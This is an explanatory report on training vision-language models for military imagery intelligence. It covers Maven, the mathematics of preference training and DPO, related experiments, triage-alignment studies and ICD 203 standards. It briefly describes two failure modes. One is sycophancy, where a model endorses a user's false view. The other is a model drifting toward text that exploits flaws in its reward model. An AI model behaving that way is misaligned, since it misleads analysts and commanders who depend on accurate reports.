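# Aligning vision-language models to analyst judgement in military intelligence

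## How imagery becomes intelligence and how models are trained on preferences

Imagery intelligence is what governments and armed forces learn from pictures of the ground taken by satellites, aircraft and drones. Trained imagery analysts report what the pictures show and what that means. In the United States, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), a Pentagon agency, does much of this work. Its field, geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), also covers maps and other data tied to a place. NGA and its suppliers now want help from vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. Such a model could draft sentences that an analyst would otherwise write.

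Aligning a model means training it to give answers that fit a standard people have chosen. Chatbot developers commonly ask raters which of two answers they prefer, then train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. An armed force could do the same with its imagery analysts. But an analyst can prefer a report that later proves wrong, or follow every rule of the profession and still mistake a truck for a missile launcher. Someone therefore has to decide whether the model should match analysts' preferences, the profession's rules or what was actually on the ground.

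Serving and former officials have described imagery work in public, mostly in general terms. The mathematics of preference training comes from general machine learning. Very little published research involves training or testing a vision-language model with serving imagery analysts.

### From a picture to a report

In a hypothetical case, a satellite image of a clearing shows six long vehicles under netting. A commander in the region wants to know what they are.

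Several choices have shaped the picture before anyone looks at it. Someone asked for an image of that clearing at that hour, often because they suspected something there, and the sensor limits what can appear. An optical camera fails under cloud and in darkness, but synthetic aperture radar works in both. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system sends out radar from different angles and calculates a greyscale picture from the echoes. The picture can be noisy, coarse and geometrically distorted.

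The next step is detection, which means noticing that something is there. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, in 2025 that an object of interest fills roughly 0.02 per cent of the field of view. A face at an airport passport gate fills about 80 per cent. The object's owners are often hiding it as well. Detection is hard, but it is still mostly a matter of seeing what is in the image. Two analysts who disagree about whether the clearing holds five vehicles or six can go back to the same image and count.

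Identification names the object at some level of detail, such as a vehicle, a launcher or a particular type of launcher. In *Sensing the Threat*, Shelby Pierson, NGA's former director for analysis, points out that "tank" is often enough for analytic purposes, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. At this stage the analyst begins to rely on judgement as well as observation. An analyst can measure a vehicle's length and compare its outline with reference images, and a colleague can repeat both steps. But the netting covers the features that distinguish a launcher from a heavy transporter, so to go further the analyst has to use information from outside the image, such as which unit has its barracks nearby or what stood in the clearing last month.

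Interpretation is almost entirely judgement. Vehicles in an image may be there to fire, train, wait for repairs, or draw attention away from somewhere else, and an analyst cannot tell which from one image alone. According to Whitworth, NGA's warning mission involves looking for departures from a baseline. Its targeting mission requires telling combatants from non-combatants. Whitworth wanted several sources to overlap before treating an identification as positive.

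Two analysts each write a report on the clearing. Report A reads: "Six missile launchers have deployed." Report B reads: "The six covered vehicles are likely (65%) launchers; heavy transporters cannot be excluded."

Report A combines a count, an identification and a claim about purpose in five words, and presents all three as observation. Report B separates what anyone can check, six covered vehicles, from what the analyst infers. Its 65% is a likelihood, meaning how probable the analyst judges a state of affairs to be. This differs from analytic confidence, which is how well founded the analyst thinks the judgement is, given the sources and reasoning. An analyst could arrive at the same 65% from one hazy image or ten good ones, and Report B does not specify which. Over many reports, readers can also check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove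 true. About 65 in 100 of the judgements an analyst puts at 65% should turn out right.

A policymaker may take the report as one paragraph among many and ask for another satellite pass, while a commander may act on it within minutes. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how a user of the Pentagon's main targeting software can select a target that AI has found, compare the weapons in reach by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the effects, all on one screen. The difference between "launchers" and "likely launchers" is easily lost on such a screen unless someone designs a place for it. Freedberg (2025) reported that NGA puts a border reading "machine-generated GEOINT" around products that no person has touched, but the border doesn't show which parts of a product are inference.

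Full-motion video, the continuous feed from a drone or aircraft, adds evidence that a still image lacks, because it shows movement. An analyst might watch a crew pull back the netting, or see one of the vehicles drive off and show its wheels. But the camera usually covers a small patch of ground, and viewers often have to describe events as they unfold, sometimes to people who are deciding whether to fire. An analyst working from a still can measure again, fetch an older image or ask a colleague, but the words "launcher moving" may reach a commander before anyone watching live video has done any of that. By then, viewers are already judging what somebody intends rather than what an object is.

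There are too few analysts to review all the video and still images collected. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drone footage went entirely unreviewed, according to CSIS. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery.

### Object detectors and vision-language models

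The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to process video that was going unwatched. Maven's core function is object detection. People draw boxes on thousands of images and name what each box contains, and a network trains on these labels. The trained network is then run on new imagery, a step called inference. For each object it detects, it returns a box, a class from a fixed list, and normally a score. The labels are a large part of the cost. Payload, a space industry news site, reported an NGA contract for data labelling worth up to $708.3 million over seven years.

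For the clearing, a detector might return six boxes labelled "launcher", each with a score of 0.6. It cannot label a vehicle as a heavy transporter if its list of classes doesn't include heavy transporters. It also cannot return "have deployed", because a box cannot show why the vehicles are there.

A vision-language model has three parts. The vision encoder turns an image into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that capture its visual features. The connector converts these embeddings into the format the language model uses for words. The language model takes the converted image and the user's question and produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each one from everything before it.

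The encoder's link to language often comes from a method named CLIP, which Ramirez and colleagues describe. Training computes an embedding for each image and each caption in a batch, then adjusts both encoders so that the embeddings of matching pairs point in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs point apart. This takes a lot of computing. The larger of the two original CLIP models trained for 18 days on 592 graphics processors. Joining a finished encoder to a finished language model takes far less. LLaVA, an openly published model, uses a linear layer as its connector and needed 8 processors for 18 hours. An agency can therefore adapt a commercial or open model instead of building one from scratch.

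Adaptation matters because a general model can fail badly on images from military sensors. In *SARLANG-1M*, Wei, Xiao and colleagues (2025) gave ordinary vision-language models pairs of optical and radar images of the same places. One model that coped with the optical image of a residential district described the radar image as a person's hand. Further training on 118,331 radar images with more than a million pieces of text brought large gains, to a level that Wei and colleagues call comparable to human experts. However, a commercial model wrote some of this text from the optical images, and the researchers transferred it to the matching radar images after removing errors and mentions of colour. Where they missed an error, training can teach a model to describe things that its own image does not contain.

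Ramirez and colleagues studied a case closer to the netted vehicles. They trained a LLaVA-type model on public US radar images from 1995 and 1996, covering ten kinds of vehicle and one geometric test object, and report 98% accuracy on fine-grained target qualities. The result concerns detectors' work more than analysts' work. Each image showed its target at the centre and in the open, and every image of a T-72 had the same caption, its name followed by "a tracked medium main battle tank". The researchers also warn that the images come from two sites, which may skew the results, since a model could partly learn the site instead of the vehicle. No serving imagery analyst had to decide what the model should write when the evidence was insufficient.

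The two kinds of system differ most in that situation. A detector can draw a wrong box, assign a wrong class or miss an object. A vision-language model writes sentences, and its language component learned from text that mixes observation with inference. It can produce "six missile launchers have deployed" as easily as "six covered vehicles", and the sentence doesn't show which part was visible in the image and which part was a guess.

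### What the public knows about their use

Detectors are widely used in operations. The Maven Smart System, a software platform Palantir builds for the Pentagon, displays their output alongside many other sources of data. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the military was using the system in every combatant command, the regional and functional headquarters that run US operations. CSIS estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users, though that figure is extrapolated from an earlier count and Palantir's own claim about growth. US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began in February 2026.

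It is harder to establish how much everyday imagery analysis the detectors do. Pierson, who argues that machines should take the first pass, wrote in January 2026 that analysts still relied heavily on scanning and identifying objects by hand. Four months later, SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reported that AI models were automating large portions of the work. Both accounts may be fair if detectors do most of the work in targeting but less in long-term monitoring, but NGA has not released figures that would confirm this. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with improving models "to meet or exceed human detection" but gives no error rates.

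Language models came later. In late 2024 Palantir brought Anthropic's model Claude onto classified networks, and Claude supplied the language functions of the Maven Smart System. CSIS cites a former Maven technology chief at NGA who described such models as absorbing thousands of detections and finding patterns in them over time. Scientific American described Claude as turning unstructured information into readable summaries. In these accounts the language model works on documents and the detectors' output, and none describes a model answering from the image itself.

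Anthropic then refused terms allowing the Pentagon to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to CSIS, Anthropic has challenged the designation in court with mixed results. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply models for classified networks. CSIS could not determine which of these models, if any, would run inside the Maven Smart System.

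The public record on vision-language models consists mostly of tests and plans. In 2025, Whitworth mentioned at least three trials of "multimodal" systems that join computer vision to text. By May 2026, SpaceNews listed multimodal models among NGA's key areas of development, and the agency's deputy director, Brett Markham, said it had neither the time nor the expertise to build frontier models itself. Companies are marketing products to meet that need. Vantor (2026), a satellite imagery firm, advertises a vision-language model that finds objects in its pictures when an analyst types a query, though the advertisement doesn't establish whether any analyst relies on it.

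Much else remains classified. *NGA Seeks Industry Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies* (Camden, 2026) reports that when NGA asked industry about future analytic technologies in July 2026, it posted the request only on a classified website. A Pentagon official declined to explain the transfer of the Maven Smart System from NGA to another office, citing operations security, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The public does not know which vision-language models, if any, are used on operational imagery, which images and reports they were trained on, how often they err, or whether analysts' choices between draft reports have entered anyone's training data. NGA lists "increasing analyst feedback to models" among its goals, but the phrase appears in a sentence about labels, so "feedback" there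 probably means correcting a bounding box.

In May 2026, NGA's present director, Michelle Bredenkamp, divided work between AI and people as many officials do. *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (Breaking Defense, 2026) quotes her as assigning volume, speed and pattern recognition to AI, and to people the question "What does this actually mean?" A detector does the work she assigns to AI, while a model that drafts reports does some of both. This division also depends on people checking the AI's output, and critics of the Iran campaign doubt that they have time to. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports these critics' worry about automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, and so act on its errors or miss what it misses.

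### Training on preferences

Preference training adjusts a model so that it gives the kind of answer raters chose. Unlike correcting a bounding box, it does not require a right answer, which is much of its appeal for work such as report writing, where a right answer may not exist for months.

Preference training starts with preference pairs. Developers show a rater one prompt, here the image of the clearing with the question "What are these vehicles?", and two answers. The rater marks one as better. An analyst might pick Report A because it is short and a commander could use it at once, or Report B because it is honest about the netting. The basic record contains the choice but not the reason for it.

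A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns such choices into scores. It gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, its reward, and ties the chance that a rater prefers A to B to the gap between the two numbers:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If 70 analysts in 100 choose Report A, the reward gap that fits is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The formula contains no information about the vehicles. It also assumes a single scale for all raters, so if the 30 who chose Report B had noticed something about the axles, their insight would only make the gap smaller.

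Nobody can collect votes on every possible report, so developers train a reward model, a second network that scores how much raters would like an answer, including answers no rater has seen. Often it is a copy of the language model with a single number as its output. Training minimises

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

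where $D$ is the collection of preference pairs, $y_w$ the answer that won, $y_l$ the one that lost, $\phi$ the adjustable numbers inside the reward model, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the collection. The loss falls as the reward model gives winners higher scores than losers.

Next, developers train the vision-language model itself to write answers that score well. If they did only that, the model could drift into strange text that exploits flaws in the reward model. So they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

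$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable numbers $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, averaged over the prompts. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

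The best possible solution to this problem is to multiply the old probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale the results so that they add up to one. In the clearing example, suppose the starting model is equally likely to write Report A and Report B, and the reward gap is the 0.85 that 70 votes in 100 imply. The analysts' opinion stays fixed while β changes. Counting only these two reports, the trained model writes Report A 70% of the time when β is 1, matching the vote. At 0.5 it does so about 84% of the time, and at 0.1 it writes Report A in all but about two cases in ten thousand.

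Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. The known solution ties rewards to probabilities, so one can turn it round and express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the remaining difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

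$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbols, with the clearing filled in:

- $x$ is the prompt: the image and the question.
- $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winning and losing answers, say Report A and Report B.
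- $D$ is the collection of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\theta$ its adjustable numbers.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model.
- β is the penalty that keeps the first close to the second.
- σ is the squeezing function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and log is the natural logarithm.

At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions equal one and the loss for every pair is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as training raises the probability of Report A relative to Report B. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order change its parameters the most.

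The image enters this process only through $x$, and the loss doesn't require the model to use the image to tell a good report from a bad one. If analysts usually choose the shorter or more decisive text, a model can lower its loss by learning to write that way about any clearing. If they favour answers that echo what they already think, training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to endorse the view a user has expressed or implied, even when it is false.

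### Four meanings of "aligned"

An official who asks for an aligned model of this kind could want any of four things, and the netted vehicles pull them apart.

One aim is to build a model that matches analysts' preferences. If 70 out of 100 analysts choose Report A, Report A is the training target. This assumes that experienced people recognise good work even when they cannot write down what makes it good.

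An official could instead want a model that meets written standards. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets nine tradecraft standards for the analytic products of US intelligence agencies, including a requirement that analysts express uncertainty. Report B is better by that measure, even if every analyst in the room had voted for Report A.

Training a model to match verified outcomes requires waiting for those outcomes. A week later the netting comes off, a second satellite pass shows what was under it, and the model earns credit based on the probability it gave to the correct answer. Report A scores best on this clearing if all six vehicles are launchers. Over hundreds of clearings, a model that always writes like Report A will score well only if it is almost always right.

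The last possibility is a model that only describes the image and leaves the judgement to an analyst. It lists six long vehicles under netting, with their positions and measurements, and the analyst decides whether to write Report A, Report B or something else.

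## The case for learning from analysts' preferences

Much of an imagery analyst's skill is tacit, meaning the analyst can use it without being able to write it down. Someone who has studied vehicle parks for fifteen years may sense that the spacing under camouflage netting is wrong for transporters, yet struggle to state a rule that a programmer could use. The same person can read two draft reports on the site and pick the better one within a minute. Preference pairs record such choices, and a model trained on thousands of them may learn regularities that appear in no manual.

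Little public evidence of tacit skill comes from imagery intelligence itself. *Explainability Starts at the Label* (2026), a post by Seekr, which sells AI tools for labelling military imagery, describes telling two classes of vehicle apart, or a shadow from an object, as "often a judgment call" that requires domain knowledge. Seekr has a commercial interest in that description, but it fits the case of the clearing reasonably well.

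Supporters of preference training can add that analysts often never find out what an image really showed. The vehicles may leave at night, and the next satellite pass may show an empty clearing. A developer who trained only on confirmed cases would have to discard this case, but an analyst can choose between two reports on it the same afternoon.

Analysts are also accountable for the reports they send out. If a report calls six transporters "launchers" and a commander strikes them, investigators will ask the analyst why. The argument is that analysts should therefore have a say in how the model weighs evidence and expresses doubt. Otherwise they must either rewrite every draft, which saves no time, or sign reasoning that isn't theirs. This strongly supports giving analysts authority over the finished report, but they already have that authority if they can edit or reject drafts, so it is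 a weaker case for preference training.

Analysts will also avoid a tool that reports in ways they distrust. Albon (2025), in *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025*, listed building the workforce's trust in AI among NGA's priorities. An experienced analyst could stop using a model within a week if it keeps writing "launchers" where the analyst would write "covered vehicles", however accurate the model is.

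Training can target the choices analysts would make on reflection, rather than treating a hurried click as final. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI should mirror human reasoning, includes a survey item about an AI that decides as the respondent would with "sufficient time and information". For imagery, the target would be the report that analysts would choose after measuring the vehicles, looking at last month's image and talking to a colleague. Supporters need only hold that analysts' considered choices are the best available guide to a good report, even if analysts are sometimes wrong. How far that holds depends on how accurate analysts are and whether training enlarges the errors they share.

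### What each kind of feedback records

The two reports on the clearing make a preference pair as they stand:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The satellite image, with the question "What are these vehicles?" |
| First answer | "Six missile launchers have deployed." |
| Second answer | "The six covered vehicles are likely (65%) launchers; heavy transporters cannot be excluded." |
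| Analyst's choice | Second answer |

The answers differ in length, in whether they state a probability or name an alternative, and in what they claim about deployment. The record doesn't show which of these differences decided the analyst's choice, or whether the analyst thought both answers were poor and chose the less bad one.

Developers can learn more from an analyst's choice if the two answers differ in only one way. If both answers use the wording of Report B but one gives 65% and the other 85%, the choice shows how strong the analyst thinks the evidence is. If both give 65% and only one mentions transporters, it shows whether the analyst thinks a reader should hear about the alternative. But each narrower pair takes up more of an analyst's scarce time.

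Edits to drafts take less extra work to collect, because analysts already make them in their ordinary work. Suppose the model drafts Report A and the analyst changes it to "Six covered vehicles, probably launchers, are parked in the clearing." A developer can treat the edited text as the preferred version and the draft as the rejected one. The edit shows where the analyst disagreed with the draft, since the analyst kept the count but removed "have deployed". It doesn't show whether a change corrects a fact, follows house style or anticipates a supervisor's taste. Unchanged words are ambiguous too, since the analyst may have confirmed the count or never checked it. Analysts editing a finished paragraph may also not think to add details, such as tyre tracks, that they would have mentioned if writing from scratch.

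An analyst can accept or reject a detection in a second, and this kind of feedback comes closest to a claim about what is on the ground. If the detector draws six boxes labelled "launcher" and the analyst rejects one, the developer learns which part of the image the analyst disputes. But the analyst may have rejected the box because the object is a different vehicle, a shadow, or irrelevant to that day's task. If the detector misses a seventh vehicle, the data will not record it unless the analyst draws a box around it.

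### SEQUOIA and the people who label

NGA already buys human judgements about imagery in bulk. Its $708 million labelling contract, SEQUOIA, is the largest of its kind the agency has awarded. When it invited bids, NGA (2024) said the labels would support Maven's detection, tracking and classification of objects, and that the contract would also cover natural language processing. The agency chose Enabled Intelligence, a five-year-old company according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* lists BAE Systems, Vantor and Whiteboard Federal among the company's partners.

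Public information about the labellers comes mostly from job adverts and publicity. An Enabled Intelligence advert for a *Geospatial AI Data Annotator* asks for US citizenship, eligibility for a top-secret clearance and the ability to follow directions and learn new information. The company actively recruits neurodivergent people for their concentration and pattern recognition. NBC Washington reported on a 14-week boot camp that prepares them, which is run with the disability nonprofit Melwood. Melwood counts more than 130 graduates, dozens of whom have moved into internships and long-term jobs at Enabled Intelligence. BAE Systems, by contrast, advertises a labelling workforce with over 2,000 government-trained and certified intelligence analysts, but this is a general sales listing and doesn't establish how many of them, if any, work on SEQUOIA.

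A second group of employees checks the labels. According to Enabled Intelligence's advert for a *Data Annotation Quality Control Analyst*, they review labelled optical, infrared and radar images and full-motion video for missed objects, wrong classes and false positives, and track patterns in the errors. Experience of labelling imagery is preferred but not required. Edwards (2026) reported in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* that Seekr joined as a subcontractor in August 2026 to add AI agents to both labelling and checking. Seekr says the agents assess label quality and send ambiguous cases to people to decide.

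Both companies cite a 95% accuracy standard, but Seekr doesn't say in its post what the checkers compare the labels with. If each label independently had a 95% chance of being right, all six vehicles in the clearing would be labelled correctly only about 74% of the time. The average can also hide poor accuracy on rare classes. Seekr raises this problem for automated labelling, but it applies to human labelling too.

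A SEQUOIA label assigns an object to a class but doesn't rank one report above another. The same cleared workforce and secure offices could in principle produce preference pairs at scale, but this would weaken the argument from tacit skill. A graduate of a 14-week course can follow a labelling guide very accurately without having spent years learning what a missile unit looks like in the field. To get preference pairs that reflect that knowledge, NGA would need time from the experienced analysts it is trying to relieve.

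### Preference training on overhead imagery

The closest published experiments used civilian satellite, aerial and drone images. In the two described here, software built the preference pairs by comparing a model's answers with those already in the dataset, and no imagery analyst helped choose between answers.

Shanker, Padmanaban and Hazra (2025), in *Geospatial Chain of Thought Reasoning for Enhanced Visual Question Answering*, worked mainly with RSVQA, a set of questions about satellite images of the Netherlands and aerial photographs of American cities. The questions are typically about whether a building is present, how many buildings there are or whether an area is rural. They had a large model write a step-by-step explanation for each known answer and a second model filter out weak explanations. They then trained a smaller vision-language model, with about eight billion parameters,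 on what was left.

For the preference stage, that smaller model answered each question eight times, with some randomness so that the answers varied. Software marked each answer right or wrong. If a question had both right and wrong answers, the software randomly picked one of each to form a pair. The researchers then used DPO to train the model directly on these pairs, with β set to 0.1.

On 14,339 test questions, the model scored 47.8% before any training and 48.4% after training on bare answers. Training on explanations raised this to 66.6% when the researchers adjusted only the connector between the vision encoder and the language model, and DPO on preference pairs then raised it to 72.3%. But the best score, 82.8%, came from adjusting the whole model on explanations without DPO. The researchers did not report results for adding DPO to that version, so the experiment doesn't show whether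 it would have improved the strongest model.

The model was poor throughout at counting, which an analyst would need for the clearing. DPO raised accuracy on counting questions from 11.8% to 16.5%, still slightly below the model's 17.6% before training. The researchers also tested on FloodNet, a set of drone images taken after Hurricane Harvey in 2017. The model scored 67.4% there after training on explanations and 59.1% after training on bare answers, but they gave no FloodNet score for DPO. Shanker and colleagues describe DPO as bringing the model's reasoning closer to "user expectations", although no users had stated their expectations.

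*RemoteShield* (Min, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a more operational problem, which is that models that do well on clean images and tidy questions can fail on hazy images and sloppy questions. The researchers made four versions of about 20,000 training examples: the original, one with simulated cloud and fog, one with a reworded question, and one with both changes. Another language model reworded the questions in styles that included clipped notes and requests written under operational pressure. People checked every reworded question, the only human step the researchers report in building the pairs.

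The starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, then answered all four versions several times. Software scored each answer from 0 to 1 against the known one. For a count, the score falls with the relative error:

$$s = \exp\left(-3\,\frac{|p-g|}{g}\right)$$

where $p$ is the model's count and $g$ the correct count, with a score of zero if the error exceeds half of $g$. If the right answer is six vehicles, "five" earns 0.61, "four" earns 0.37 and "two" earns nothing. The best and worst answers across all four versions became the preference pair, and DPO trained on that pair twice, once with the clean input and once with the version in which both image and question had changed. The next table compares accuracy on clean inputs with accuracy after both changes.

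| Task | RemoteShield | Starting model | Best other model on changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the type of scene | 75.13% → 70.73% | 68.23% → 63.33% | RemoteReasoner, 65.37% → 54.63% |
| Answering questions | 89.47% → 86.65% | 71.38% → 58.34% | EarthDial, 92.84% → 79.96% |
| Locating a described object | 68.50% → 64.40% | 53.95% → 49.35% | InternVL3.5, 55.20% → 45.55% |

When the researchers trained only on the winning answers, accuracy at locating objects in the changed inputs was 58.20%, compared with 64.40% when they trained on pairs of winning and losing answers. This supports learning from comparisons, since a collection of good reports alone would lack information about what to avoid.

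The method has a drawback for intelligence work. It trains the model to give the same answer to a hazy image as to a clear one. Min and colleagues designed the haze to leave the scene's content intact, but under heavier cloud a model trained this way might still report six vehicles when only three were visible. An analyst comparing drafts could reward the one that reported that only three were visible. The software could not, because every version of an example shared one correct answer.

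Both experiments show that preference training can improve answers about overhead images. However, their "preferences" are correctness labels in another form, so the experiments offer little evidence about learning from analysts' judgement.

### Aligning decision aids to individual medics

The closest military work on whether people trust a system more when it decides as they would is in medicine. In 2022 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme called In the Moment. DARPA (2022) observed that two seasoned leaders facing the same scenario may make different tactical decisions, often with no single right answer. According to DARPA's *In the Moment* page, the research question is whether aligning an AI system to an individual makes that person more willing to delegate to it.

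This requires a way to describe how a person makes decisions. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) took its attributes, such as risk aversion, from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. Its scenarios were written so that each choice reflects a high or low level of an attribute. Kitware, a contractor on the programme, built aids that use such attributes. According to its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and simple arithmetic then selects the option closest to the person's profile.

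Suppose a medic scores 0.2 out of 1 on "merit focus", the tendency to rank patients by their moral responsibility for the situation. If treating a wounded attacker first rates 0.1 and treating the victim first rates 0.9, Kitware's decision aid chooses the attacker, because 0.1 is closer to the medic's score. For a medic at 0.8, it would choose the victim. Kitware steers the model with a few worked examples in its instructions rather than with preference training, but the aim of matching a particular person's judgement is similar.

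McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, tested the idea with military medical staff. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. They measured merit focus and three other attributes: favouring patients from one's own unit, protecting one's own safety, and searching for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones. The researchers used each participant's responses to a set of scenarios to build a profile, then showed them decisions from an aid close to that profile, an aid far from it and an unaligned baseline. Participants rated their trust in each and chose which they would delegate to.

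Alignment predicted trust only weakly. The correlation was 0.22 when the aid matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The delegation result looks much stronger, since participants chose the aligned aid over the baseline in 85% of forced choices. The findings are compatible because a person who trusts both aids almost equally still has to pick one. In a separate virtual reality exercise, the profiles also predicted the order in which participants treated casualties and whom they evacuated.

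Other trials connected to the programme either support this finding or have not yet reported results. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with 263 civilians who had no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI's triage decisions matched the participant's own. Explanations helped most when the two already agreed, and the researchers suggested that explanations reinforce trust rather than create it. In trials in October 2025, British medics reviewed the decisions of a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was AI. Dstl, the UK defence laboratory that ran the trials, describes their design in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* but gives no results.

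These studies support the adoption argument in triage, but they measured trust and willingness to delegate, not whether an aligned aid would save more patients.

### Why a vehicle differs from a triage decision

In a passage that Smith and colleagues quote, In the Moment defines difficult domains as those where "trusted decision-makers disagree; no right answer exists". Analysts disagree about the netted vehicles in the clearing, but a right answer exists, and lifting the netting would settle the disagreement. Two medics, by contrast, can know everything about an attacker and a victim and still disagree about whom to treat first, because they rank moral claims differently. Matching a medic's priorities is therefore a reasonable aim in itself, but matching an analyst's belief that the vehicles are launchers is worth little if they are transporters. It might even raise the analyst's trust in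 the model when the analyst is wrong.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* generalises the distinction by making delegation depend on how well a system's values match one's own, how accurate its beliefs are and what actions it can take. In the triage studies, the researchers varied only the match in values. For identifying a vehicle, accuracy matters most. When DARPA launched the programme, it drew a comparison with medical imaging. Daigle (2022) reported in *AI effort from DARPA seeks to enhance decision-making during military ops* that researchers in that field can evaluate systems even when skilled experts disagree. But two radiologists who disagree about a tumour are usually disagreeing about a fact, so their case is closer to identifying a vehicle than to triage.

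Some of an imagery analyst's decisions resemble triage. Suppose two analysts both see a 65% chance that the vehicles under a camouflage net are launchers. One wants to warn the commander at once, because people could die if a launcher is missed. The other wants to wait for the next satellite pass, because three false alarms this month have made the commander stop listening. Finding out what the vehicles were would not show which analyst had the better policy. How soon to warn, what to put in the first sentence and how much detail to include all depend partly on priorities, so it is sensible to train on experienced analysts' choices in these matters. However, those priorities may be the commander's as much as the analyst's, and analysts' choices would record only their guesses at what the commander's priorities are.

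## The case for training to written analytic standards

Analysts can disagree about how soon to warn or how much doubt to express in a report's first sentence. US intelligence agencies settled part of this question in ICD 203, which sets out what an analytic product must contain. Supporters of training a model to these rules can point out that the rules are public and bind every analyst. A grader can also apply them on the day of the report, before anyone knows whether its judgements were correct. The rules exist partly because experienced analysts once agreed with one another and were wrong, which is the situation that training on analysts' preferences handles worst.

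### Where ICD 203 came from

In October 2002 the intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction that was badly wrong. A presidential commission later found that virtually all their information on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons plants came from one source, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. According to *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), a statement from the agencies' research funder, IARPA, analysts also discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and policymakers never received the evidence of fabrication. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, a 2018 paper by Alexandru Marcoci and two co-authors, says that inquiries into the estimate and into the attacks of 11 September 2001 put most of the blame on the agencies.

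The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence, including its objectivity, independence from politics and tradecraft (McMahon, 2024, *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*). The first Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 followed on 21 June 2007, according to the Federation of American Scientists notice *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*.

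James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the current version of ICD 203 in January 2015. Later technical amendments concern annual training and the ombuds, an official who hears analysts' complaints about bias and politicisation. ODNI's online list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included ICD 203 in April 2026. The published text contains no standard written for AI.

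### What the standards require of an imagery report

Five of the nine standards in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of ICD 203, bear hardest on imagery.

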